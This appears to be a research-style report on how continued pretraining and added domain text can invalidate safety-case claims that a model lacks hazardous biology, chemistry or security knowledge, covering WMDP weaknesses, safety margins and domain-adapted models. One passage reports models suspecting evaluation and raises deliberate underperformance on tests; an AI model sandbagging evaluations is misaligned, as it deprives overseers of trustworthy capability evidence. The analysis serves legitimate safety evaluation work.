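# Continued pretraining and added domain data as threats to claims that an AI model lacks hazardous knowledge

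## What it means to claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge

An inability claim is a claim that an AI model cannot do a harmful task, or help someone do it, even when seriously tested. Developers of large language models have relied on such claims to justify releasing their products, especially when the concern is biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The reasoning is roughly that a would-be attacker lacks some piece of hazardous knowledge (facts and know-how that would materially help someone cause mass harm) and the model lacks it too, so the model is of little use to the attacker even if he gets around all its refusals.

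A model's knowledge comes from its training data, and training often continues after the safety tests. The developer, or anyone else with the weights, may do continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of raw text. The text often comes from a single field, such as biology, chemistry or computer security, to make the model more useful to people who work in it. Afterward, the claim that the model lacks hazardous knowledge may no longer be true, and the original test results can't show whether it is.

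### How training puts knowledge into a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It works on tokens, the short words and word fragments into which software cuts a text. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and keeps nudging the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that this process pushes down is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is the average

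L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

A model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Encoding some virology helps it predict how a sentence in a virology paper ends, so a model that sees enough such papers ends up with virology in its weights, although nobody set out to teach it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, make the general point that developers discover a model's capabilities after training and do not define them beforehand. Unlike an aircraft engineer, who can check a plane against a specification, a model developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

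O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase with a larger share of instructive and domain-specific material. Fine-tuning, which usually comes next, is a shorter round of training on narrower data, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers use it to shape how the model responds. Continued pretraining differs from fine-tuning mainly in the amount and kind of text, since both change the same weights by lowering a loss.

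### Safety cases

An inability claim is usually the central part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases come from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry, and stresses that engineers are supposed to keep them up to date from the start of development through decommissioning.

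*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case. The objective is the standard that the system has to meet, which the paper illustrates with a limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments are the chain of claims that leads to the objective, and the evidence is the support for those claims, such as test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds: which model, with what training, open to whom, and for how long. The method assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think it can produce false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that it works.

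Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They define inability as the system not being capable of the harmful act "even absent any safeguards". In a control argument, safeguards stop the system from doing the act, and in a trustworthiness argument, the system could do it but reliably won't. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of the three. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a similar view in a 2024 post about safety cases for more capable systems, calling lack of capability probably the "cleanest argument" that the models of that time would not cause a catastrophe.

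The cyber template starts with the objective of no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for this because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. The developer then picks risk models, each made up of an attacker, a type of attack and a target, and starts with the easiest, on the theory that a model that can't enable the basic scenarios is unlikely to enable the hard ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer turns each scenario into tasks that testers can run, and measures whether the model raises the non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". At every step, the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about something measurable, and each replacement depends on an assumption.

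### The four premises

Without the notation, an inability claim about knowledge comes down to four premises:

1. The harm needs certain knowledge.
2. The tests measure that knowledge.
3. The model fails the tests despite full effort.
4. The model in use is the model tested.

All of them have to hold together, and excellent work on the tests won't rescue a claim whose last premise is false.

Suppose a company releases a small model that scores 30% on a four-choice test of sensitive virology, where blind guessing gives 25%. The company's experts have judged that scores would become concerning at about 60%. A hospital group then continues the model's pretraining on two billion tokens of ordinary medical journals.

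The first premise to fail is that the model in use is the model that was tested, and it fails as soon as the weights are adjusted. The hospital is then using a different model from the one that scored 30%, so the evidence no longer covers it. The adjustment doesn't by itself make the hospital's version dangerous, and that version may well score 30% again.

The other premises can also weaken, though less visibly. The premise of full effort may fail because the prompts and methods that drew the best performance from the old model may not suit the new one, and a tool that was useless before may start to help once the journals have filled in a missing piece. The journals may also teach virology that the test questions don't cover, in which case the score stays flat while the knowledge grows. Scores can also rise without a gain in knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues found. They trained models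 on biology papers rewritten to be false, expecting scores on a test of hazardous biology to drop. In models that had never seen the relevant material, scores often rose. They suspect that biology-like text, even when false, made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Even the premise that the harm requires certain knowledge can be wrong, because the developer's list of what an attacker needs reflects how humans would cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a language model whose training included genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. This is speculation, but it is more relevant when a developer adds domain data.

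### WMDP, the main proxy test

A published test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so researchers use a proxy test with questions on harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous kind. The standard one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues describe in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and built for over $200,000. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, aiming at precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions, but the version in current use has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408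 in chemistry. Comparing scores across papers therefore needs some care.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may still be unable to put the facts together into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on abilities that the test format leaves out, such as interpreting images or using tools.

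Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP scores track more sensitive knowledge. While writing the biology part, they removed 122 questions for containing sensitive information and kept these as a private set. Two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, and scores on both sets fell together after the team applied a method for removing hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that WMDP stands in for more sensitive questions of the same type, but it is narrow, because it covers two models and one field, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones. It does not establish whether WMDP scores also indicate how much a model could help with an actual weapon.

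Another weakness of the multiple-choice format is that a test-taker can often guess the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, against 25% for blind guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42% and reports that options like "All of the above" are usually right. It also gives stronger evidence from gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The model got 172 biology questions right in all 24 possible orderings of the answers, and it still got 39 of them right in every ordering when shown only the options, without the question. The cyber part may have a similar flaw. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack had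 raised a model's accuracy, and in 14% of the 7 others. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence.

Shortcuts such as picking the longest answer matter a good deal for small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline only until it reached 50% on the public biology questions, four points above the score from always picking the longest answer. They therefore rely on two cleaned-up versions of the test. One keeps 868 questions, after dropping all those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, corrected for length, so that the model can't compare the options. A claim that some new text raised or did not raise hazardous knowledge is much easier to trust when it rests on versions like these.

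Ordinary open models now score so high on WMDP that it can't support a plain claim that they lack hazardous knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on WMDP's biology part of 78.1% for CWM, a coding model, 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder, and just over 86% for both gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. It concludes that CWM is on par with or below similarly capable open models. That may be a fair argument for releasing CWM, given what people can already download, but it only addresses added risk. A claim that CWM lacks hazardous knowledge would need other evidence.

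### The safety margin, and why failed tests set no ceiling

The safety margin is the gap between a model's measured ability and the level at which the claim would fail. For the invented virology model it is 60 minus 30, or 30 points. In general, let T be the level at which the claim fails and A the ability that the testers measured. Two further quantities eat into the margin T − A: the ability that the testers failed to draw out, e, and the ability that later training adds, d. The claim holds as long as

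A + e + d < T

Testers observe only A. Continued pretraining is a matter of d, and most of the argument over testing in general is about e.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that e has no known upper limit. A model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right method. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools through which it works, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The weights did not change, and the apparent margin of 95 points turned out to be zero.

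This result is strong evidence against treating a model's failures as the limit of its ability, but it doesn't rule out claims of inability entirely. The exploit tasks required many steps and good tools. Better testing methods presumably reveal less extra ability when a model only has to recall a fact in a multiple-choice test, though it may still hold knowledge that later training has suppressed. Barnett and Thiergart also concede that for misuse by people, testers don't have to find a model's absolute limit, only to be better than attackers at finding what it can do. Anthropic's 2024 post describes reading transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was really trying, using the best prompts available, fine-tuning on the test itself where possible, and looking for sudden drops in score as models get larger. Testers who have safeguard-free versions and the right to fine-tune have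 an advantage over outside attackers, but they lose most of it once the weights are public.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its two newest models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic is concerned that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspecting a test is very different from deliberately underperforming on it, but a tester now has to rule out deliberate underperformance before using a low score as evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

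A careful safety case leaves room for e and d in advance. Buhl and colleagues' example includes a buffer for one year of better prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training that uses up to 10% of the original pretraining compute. Beyond that, the developer has to prepare a new case. The buffer limits the compute used for additional training but not its subject matter. The final training phase of the models in *Deep Ignorance* used 50 billion tokens, including extra domain material, which was about 9% of all their training tokens. A phase of that size made up entirely of virology would fit inside the buffer.

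### Where developers still make inability claims

Since 2025, the leading laboratories have been moving away from the plain claim that their models lack hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues collect that year's announcements. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that a model might reach the company's own critical level within months.

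By late 2026, Anthropic was framing the claim in terms of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel ones. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same verdict because that model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

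Below CB-2, then, Anthropic no longer argues that its models are incapable and instead relies on controls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two as one underlying model. The version open to everyone has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and people must apply for access to the other. Anthropic still judges that this model does not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence from the new card. Expert teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Most participants said that they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it (13 of 16 in a scenario on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria), and graders estimated that it saved 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,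 and Anthropic described failures of judgment, such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

thezvi agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic never states what score would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious gap. Without T there is no margin to compute, and outsiders can't tell whether a modest gain has used up a tenth of it or nearly all. The threshold isn't fixed either: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to its policy.

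The kind of ability these models are said to lack has also changed. At CB-2, Anthropic mainly cites poor judgment about which ideas are new and workable, and hardly mentions missing facts. Training on more biology text would clearly add facts, but it is much less clear that it would improve judgment. This claim may therefore be less vulnerable to added data than the older kind, though that shouldn't be taken for granted. The same pattern holds in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, according to Help Net Security, so Anthropic could not credibly claim that the model is unable to find known types of flaw. The remaining claim, in the Opus 5.5 card, is that Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

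Even when a laboratory fully controls its models, it may release a different model from the one tested. thezvi reports that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, received an early version from the same line as Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. In this case, the mismatch happened to err on the side of caution.

Claims that a model lacks hazardous facts are still made mainly about smaller models, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and models whose developers removed hazardous material from the pretraining data. Such a claim is more believable for a small model, but open release makes it harder to rely on, because the developer no longer controls what text the model is trained on next and, as Goemans and colleagues note, can't effectively take the model offline once copies circulate. After the first download, the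 developer can no longer vouch that the model in use is the one it tested. O'Brien and colleagues responded by testing their filtered models under further training, and reported that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Stating the amount of training tested lets a later developer who plans to add more see that the evidence doesn't cover it.

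## How extra pretraining and domain text raise specific capabilities

The ability that later training adds to a model (d in the safety margin inequality) depends on which text a developer adds, how often the model sees it, and in what form. The length of the training run is a poor guide to d. Research teams have published before-and-after scores for a fair number of models trained further on biology, chemistry or security text. They mostly wanted better assistants for people in those fields, but their results also show how much added domain data can change a model's scores.

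### Six ways to add data

- More training on the same mix. The developer runs pretraining for longer on text in the same proportions as before. Every field grows in step, and rare topics stay rare.
- Continued pretraining on one field. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, trained Llama 3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 5.1 billion tokens of raw security text, which turned it into Foundation-Sec-8B.
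- Upsampling a field late in pretraining. The developer raises one field's share in the closing phase, often called annealing, when the adjustments to the weights get smaller and smaller. Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *TheBioCollection*, trained on biology data from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) that predates annealing, because they think most of the high-impact learning happens in that phase.
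- Synthetic rewrites of a small corpus. A language model turns a small collection of documents into paraphrases, textbook chapters and short questions with answers, and the developer trains on the results. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, built two security models this way. They call the stage mid-training, because it comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning and uses data closer to the intended use than raw web pages are.
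- Biological sequences. DNA, proteins and small molecules can all be written as strings of letters. A model trained on them with the usual next-word objective learns patterns that no English sentence may ever have stated.
- Domain question-and-answer fine-tuning. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, generated 266,000 security conversations for this purpose. Fine-tuning usually counts the loss only on the answer, whereas pretraining counts it on every token. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, cite evidence that new facts taught at this stage can make a model hallucinate, so they put the knowledge in earlier, through continued pretraining.

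Few projects use only one of these kinds of addition. Seo and colleagues' corpus contains sequences, prose descriptions and questions with checkable answers, all used as pretraining data. A developer therefore can't tell from the text's format which kind of addition it is, and has to look at what the text contains, how much there is and when the model sees it.

A newer web crawl is harder to classify, though it is often more of the same mix. Suryanto and colleagues ran a classifier over FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages from 2013 to 2024, and flagged 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6%, as likely security text. At that rate, a refresh of one trillion tokens would add about 6 billion tokens of security text, more than the entire corpus behind Foundation-Sec-8B. The refresh is still more of the same mix if security text keeps its 0.6% share, but it becomes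 a domain data addition if that share rises.

Developers can raise the share of domain text in their pretraining data unintentionally. Kassianik and colleagues found that FineWeb's English-language filter would remove descriptions of software vulnerabilities, because they are so full of code and abbreviations that they don't look like English. A developer who relaxes such a filter to keep more pages also adds security text.

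The share of security text in a crawl is also hard to measure. Yu and colleagues ran their own classifier over FineWeb and kept 15.3 billion tokens, about a sixth of what the other team flagged. Removing near-duplicates left 2.57 billion. Any such figure is hard to interpret unless you know the classifier, the cutoff and whether duplicates were counted.

When a stronger model rewrites training documents, it may fill gaps with facts that the originals never contained. A list of the source documents would then understate what the new model learned, because some of the domain data came from the rewriter. Ovadia and colleagues gave their rewriting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the source document each time so that it would transform the document and not draw on its own memory. They also had a model score every rewrite and dropped those rated below 8 out of 10, but they acknowledge that the checker came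 from the same family as the writer and may share its blind spots. Yu and colleagues had much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite some of their web pages.

### How a model picks up a rare fact

Suppose a few dozen web pages state where in the cell a little-studied protein is located, and a model is trained on one of them. At the word that names the location, the model gives the correct token a probability of, say, 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. The next weight update makes that token only slightly more likely, because each update averages over a great deal of text. Seo and colleagues used 8.4 million tokens per update, so a ten-token statement would account for about a millionth of the average.

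Later training steps on unrelated text push the same weights in other directions, which partly undoes the change made by training on a fact. If the fact doesn't come up again for a long time, the model ends up roughly where it started, but if it comes up often enough, the small changes accumulate. Once the fact's probability passes one half, it is the model's most likely completion, and a tester will see it.

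A model trained on repeated copies of one sentence can become very good at completing it and still fail when a question puts the same information in a different order, because it has learned the wording along with the fact. When several pages word the statement differently, they share only the fact, so training reinforces it every time. This is probably why models learn more from a small corpus when it is rewritten in varied ways. Ovadia and colleagues cite earlier studies, some of them their own, which found that varied rephrasings improve how well models acquire knowledge.

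Their own experiment partly supports the idea. They generated about 1.2 billion tokens of rewrites from a small set of expert-approved security documents and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them for two passes. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on about 2.4 billion tokens of raw text, made up of the original documents and the Primus corpus, and then fine-tuned both models identically. The raw text helped, but the rewrites did better on nearly every test with a corpus half the size. Since the raw corpus also contained a lot of ordinary web text, the comparison mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of better sources.

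Yu and colleagues tested whether removing duplicates from training text helps a model learn about security. They took the 1.21 billion tokens that their classifier rated most clearly about security and removed near-duplicates, which left 0.23 billion. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes on the deduplicated text and, separately, on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original set, duplicates included. The deduplicated text gave clearly better scores on multiple-choice security questions, so more distinct facts helped more than extra copies at the same number of tokens.

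Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in fine-tuning across more than 100 models. When they repeated the same DNA examples in training, accuracy on familiar pathways (chains of molecular interactions) rose from about 0.68 after one pass to about 0.90 after sixteen. On pathways the model had never seen, accuracy peaked at around 0.73 after two to four passes and was back to 0.68 after thirty-two. In the protein task, they trained a small model on five times as many examples for a single pass. Its score on unfamiliar species doubled from 0.11 to 0.22, although most of the gain came from the first half of the extra data.

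None of these experiments measures how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It describes what happened when a small chemistry model was further pretrained on either of two collections of molecules. The collections shared only four molecules but contained the same building blocks at broadly similar frequencies. Even so, the model learned far more about those building blocks from one collection than from the other. The paper suggests that small differences in frequency may matter a good deal, but this is only a guess, since the collections may differ in other ways too.

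### Dose and compute

The dose of a topic is how much relevant material the model sees, counted in tokens and in repetitions. It can vary greatly with little change in total compute. RedSage started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to Suryanto and colleagues. RedSage added 11.7 billion tokens of web text, including some general educational material to limit forgetting, and 0.85 billion tokens of curated security documents. Together these equal 0.035% of the original training tokens. The rewrites in MiST, counted twice because the model saw them twice, come to less than 0.01%.

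For Qwen3-8B-Base, the 10% compute buffer in Buhl and colleagues' example would be about 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly 290 times the 12.5 billion in RedSage's run. If 0.6% of ordinary web text is about security, then in 12.5 billion tokens of it, about 75 million would be on security. RedSage's run probably contained about a hundred times as many, using the same compute.

These projects also used modest hardware. The MiST team trained on 8 GPUs, Seo and colleagues on 16, and the RedSage team on 32.

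A developer can also change how much a model trains on domain text by weighting the data sources. In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B on 16.4 billion tokens, half of them general web text. They had only 0.43 billion tokens of chemistry exercises and molecule descriptions, but they made almost four passes over this text, for 1.64 billion tokens of training. A summary that gives only the size of each source would not show this repetition.

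The effect of extra pretraining depends on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as well as the number of tokens. Starting from the same model, the RedSage team used a rate of 0.0000025 and the MiST team used a peak rate 20 times higher. With a higher rate, the model learns more per token, but training is more likely to overwrite what it already knows. This could be one reason MiST's gains are much bigger than RedSage's, although the two teams also used different tests.

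Researchers can sometimes predict in advance what extra training will buy. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that relates performance to model size and amount of data. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, fitted one to 109 runs in which they first trained models on short texts and then continued on long ones. Their measure is a loss on words that depend on something far back in the text, and it follows

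loss = A/N^α + B₁/D₁^β₁ + B₂/D₂^β₂ + C

where N is the number of weights, D₁ the tokens in the first stage, D₂ the tokens in the second, and the other letters are constants that they fitted. The formula predicted the results of larger models than any in the fit with an average error below 2%.

The formula has a separate term for each stage, so doubling D₂ lowers the loss by the same amount however large D₁ was, and each further doubling brings a smaller improvement. Qiao and colleagues also tried a version that pooled the tokens into a single total, but it predicted less well. If the same held for domain knowledge, the effect of added data would depend on how much the model had seen in the later stage, and the ratio to its original training would matter little. This is only an analogy, because their models had at most 1.2 billion weights and they measured how well the models handled long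 documents, not knowledge of a field. They also present the formula as valid only over a finite range, since it would eventually predict a negative loss.

### Measured gains

The table gives results for six domain-adapted models. All scores are percentages except the chemistry row, which counts correct answers. The teams used different tests, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Base model | Domain material added | Domain score | General score |
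|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 5.1 billion tokens of security text | Matching vulnerabilities to weakness types: 63.0 → 72.0 | 61.7 → 59.3 |
| Yu and colleagues, retested by Suryanto and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.76 billion tokens of security text | Mean of nine security tests: 68.5 → 71.7 | 68.2 → 64.8 |
| Suryanto and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.7 billion web tokens (part general) and 0.85 billion curated | Mean of the same nine tests: 80.8 → 84.6 | 70.9 → 69.2 |
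| Ovadia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 1.2 billion tokens of rewrites, seen twice, then fine-tuning | Mean of thirteen security tests: 48.6 → 61.7 | 82.5 → 85.8 |
| Kalamkar and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 16.4 billion tokens, half of them general | Correct reaction products out of 4,062: 2 → 201 | Not reported |
| Seo and colleagues | Gravity-16B-A3B | 52.6 billion tokens of biology data and 54 billion of research papers | Own biology suite: 22.3 → 49.9 | 69.9 → 69.0, against a model given only the general and scientific text |

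In security, the gains are uneven across tests. Suryanto and colleagues tested their curated documents separately from the web text. The 0.85 billion curated tokens raised the mean score by 3.6 points, while the 11.7 billion web tokens raised it by 1.9. Nearly four-fifths of the 3.6-point gain came from two of the nine tests. On one of them, which requires the model to match a vulnerability to its type in a standard catalogue of over 900 weaknesses, the score rose from 63.5 to 78.6. Foundation-Sec-8B improved most on the same task, and MiST's score on it rose from 53.5 to 73.9. This task is close to the best case for added text, because published vulnerability records usually include the catalogue label and a model trained on many of them is repeatedly exposed to the pairing.

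Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. Foundation-Sec-8B improved by about 4 points on a set of threat-intelligence questions, scored the same on a second test and lost about 1 point on a third. RedSage gained less than a point on a benchmark that its developers generated from curated documents in its training data. Its starting model already scored 84% there, so it probably already knew most of the answers. In the RedSage team's tests, choosing a newer general model raised scores more than adding security text to an older one. Llama 3.1-8B scored 75.4 and Foundation-Sec-8B scored 76.9, while Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.8 with no security training beyond its ordinary mix.

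The Primus result shows how much a reported gain can depend on who reports it. Yu and colleagues describe a 15.88% improvement in their aggregate score. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a survey of security models, repeats the figure as 15.88 percentage points, which would normally be a much larger gain. When the RedSage team ran the same model on its nine tests, it was 3.2 points ahead of its starting model, with a gain of 26 points on one test and a loss of 18 on another. The CAI survey also describes a 70-billion-weight model trained on a curated corpus of only 126 million words, which outperformed specialised models given about 20 times as much data. It scored 71.8% on the threat-intelligence questions. Kassianik and colleagues measured 67.8% for Llama 3.1-70B, a close relative of the model it was built from, so the gain there may be about four points.

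The chemistry results show that how training text is split into tokens can matter more than the amount of text. Chemists write molecules as strings of letters and symbols, and the standard Llama tokenizer cuts these strings into fragments with no chemical meaning. Kalamkar and colleagues ran the same training twice, once with the standard vocabulary and once after adding 17,795 new tokens, most of them common pieces of molecules. The second model predicted 2,507 reaction products correctly, compared with 201 for the first. Both trained on the same documents with the same weights, so nobody could have predicted the difference from a description of the data. The corpus also contained training examples of the same kinds of task, with the test questions held out, which suggests that part of the improvement came from practice with the format.

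A smaller chemistry result is harder to trust. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen2's score in university-level chemistry from 79.17 to 83.33, and calls this a substantial improvement. Those scores match 19 and 20 correct answers out of 24, so if the test had 24 questions, the model gained only one correct answer.

### TheBioCollection

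TheBioCollection, from July 2026, shows how much domain data a team can assemble from public sources. Seo and colleagues converted databases of small molecules, proteins, DNA and RNA, cells and pathways into 52.6 billion tokens of text. They ran standard biology software over many records and added the output to the text as sentences, so the corpus contains facts that don't appear in published prose. They also built exercises with checkable answers, including 12 million about how proteins bind to other molecules. The corpus and the model trained on it are public.

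They chose Gravity-16B-A3B partly because its pretraining included no biology corpus, which makes it easier to attribute gains to their data. The lack of biology data also leaves the model more room to improve than a typical model has. The overall score on their 1,650-question suite rose from 0.223 to 0.499 (one sentence in the paper gives 0.449, but the results table supports the higher figure).

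Seo and colleagues trained a second model on the general and scientific text alone, which gives a more informative comparison. That text included 54 billion tokens of research papers and preprints, mostly from PubMed. This model reached 0.385, so nearly 60% of the improvement came without the specially built corpus. Seo and colleagues plausibly credit much of this to the biology in the papers. However, their starting checkpoint had not yet been through annealing, which normally improves a model at most things, and they report no run on purely non-biological text that would separate the effect of annealing from that of the biology.

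The further gains from the corpus were concentrated in tasks that published prose covers badly. Scores rose from 0.226 to 0.468 for locating features in DNA and RNA, and from 0.297 to 0.645 for designing proteins that bind to a target. The score for predicting how cells respond when researchers alter a gene fell from 0.624 to 0.498, which the team attributes to thin coverage of cells in the corpus. The score for designing proteins from a written description also fell, from 0.586 to 0.522, but this decline is less clear-cut because the model trained on text alone often produced degenerate sequences and still scored higher.

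General ability fell only slightly here and in most of the other studies. The average on five language tests fell by 0.9 points, and the largest single drop was 2.1. Foundation-Sec-8B lost 2.4 points on a broad knowledge test and RedSage's base model lost 1.6 on average, while Primus lost 3.4. Most teams mix in general text to limit the forgetting. MiST improved on general tests, probably because its training included general instruction data at every stage. A developer who tracks general benchmarks may therefore see hardly any sign that added domain text has changed the model.

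### Recalling facts and using them

Added text seems to improve a model's recall of facts in a field before its ability to do the work, and MiST is the clearest example. Ovadia and colleagues report that its score on threat-intelligence questions rose from 58.2 to 79.3, but it remained poor at recognising vulnerabilities in code. PrimeVul tests this by pairing a vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version and requiring the model to judge both correctly. MiST's score on it rose from 2% to 10%, and from 13% to 15% with step-by-step reasoning.

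Then they fine-tuned both MiST and the original Qwen models on PrimeVul's training examples. MiST gained considerably more, at both sizes and with both styles of prompt. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on three other security tasks. MiST stayed ahead throughout, and its behaviour changed less. MiST had already been fine-tuned on security conversations by then, so the advantage doesn't come from the rewritten text alone. Fesser and colleagues likewise found that continued pretraining on biology text made later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more effective, with the largest gains after reinforcement learning and on unfamiliar problems.

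Developers of chemistry models use this order deliberately. *Chem-R* (2025) describes a first phase that teaches a model to match different names for the same compound, and to match starting materials to products, without any reasoning. Training in structured reasoning comes afterward and relies on those matches.

It isn't always clear whether a task tests recall or skill. Yu and colleagues classify matching vulnerabilities to weakness types as reasoning, because many types differ only subtly. Yet training on raw text alone raised scores substantially, so at least part of the task must be recall. Kalamkar and colleagues found that their chemistry model became much better at judging whether a drug can enter the brain, while its error in predicting solubility nearly tripled. On questions that required linking two facts from different areas of biology, TheBioCollection's model scored 0.507 and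 the model trained on text alone scored 0.493, a gap of about two questions in 150.

The MiST result is the worrying one for inability claims that rest on missing skill. The extra training made the skill easier to teach, so a later developer could add it with a short round of fine-tuning. But a tester who ran PrimeVul right after the extra training would have seen a weak model and might have concluded that little had changed.

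### What these studies did not measure

Eight of these studies trained a language model on domain text and measured the change. Four were in security, two in chemistry and two in biology. Their main results all used ordinary domain benchmarks, and none included a score on WMDP or any other proxy for hazardous knowledge.

A few of the tests cover topics close to hazardous knowledge. On the offensive security section of RedSage's benchmark, the score rose from 88.2 to 88.7. The chemistry suite that Kalamkar and colleagues used includes a toxicity task, but it concerns drug safety, and scores stayed at or near zero with or without the extra training. Ovadia and colleagues include a preliminary safety evaluation and state that it doesn't establish how well the model would resist adaptive or tool-assisted attacks.

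The before-and-after figures therefore measure d for exam questions, vulnerability catalogues and reaction prediction. They can't be subtracted from a safety margin measured on WMDP, because an ordinary security or biology score may rise a lot while hazardous knowledge rises a little, or the reverse. Experiments would need to measure both ordinary and hazardous knowledge to show whether training on harmless text also increases hazardous knowledge.

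## Whether harmless domain text also raises hazardous knowledge

Most of the domain text developers add to their models is adjacent data, meaning harmless material from the same field as the hazardous knowledge. Ordinary medical journals are adjacent to research on dangerous viruses, and an organic chemistry textbook is adjacent to the chemistry of weapons. A developer who adds such material may argue that the model still lacks hazardous knowledge because the new corpus contains no hazardous documents.

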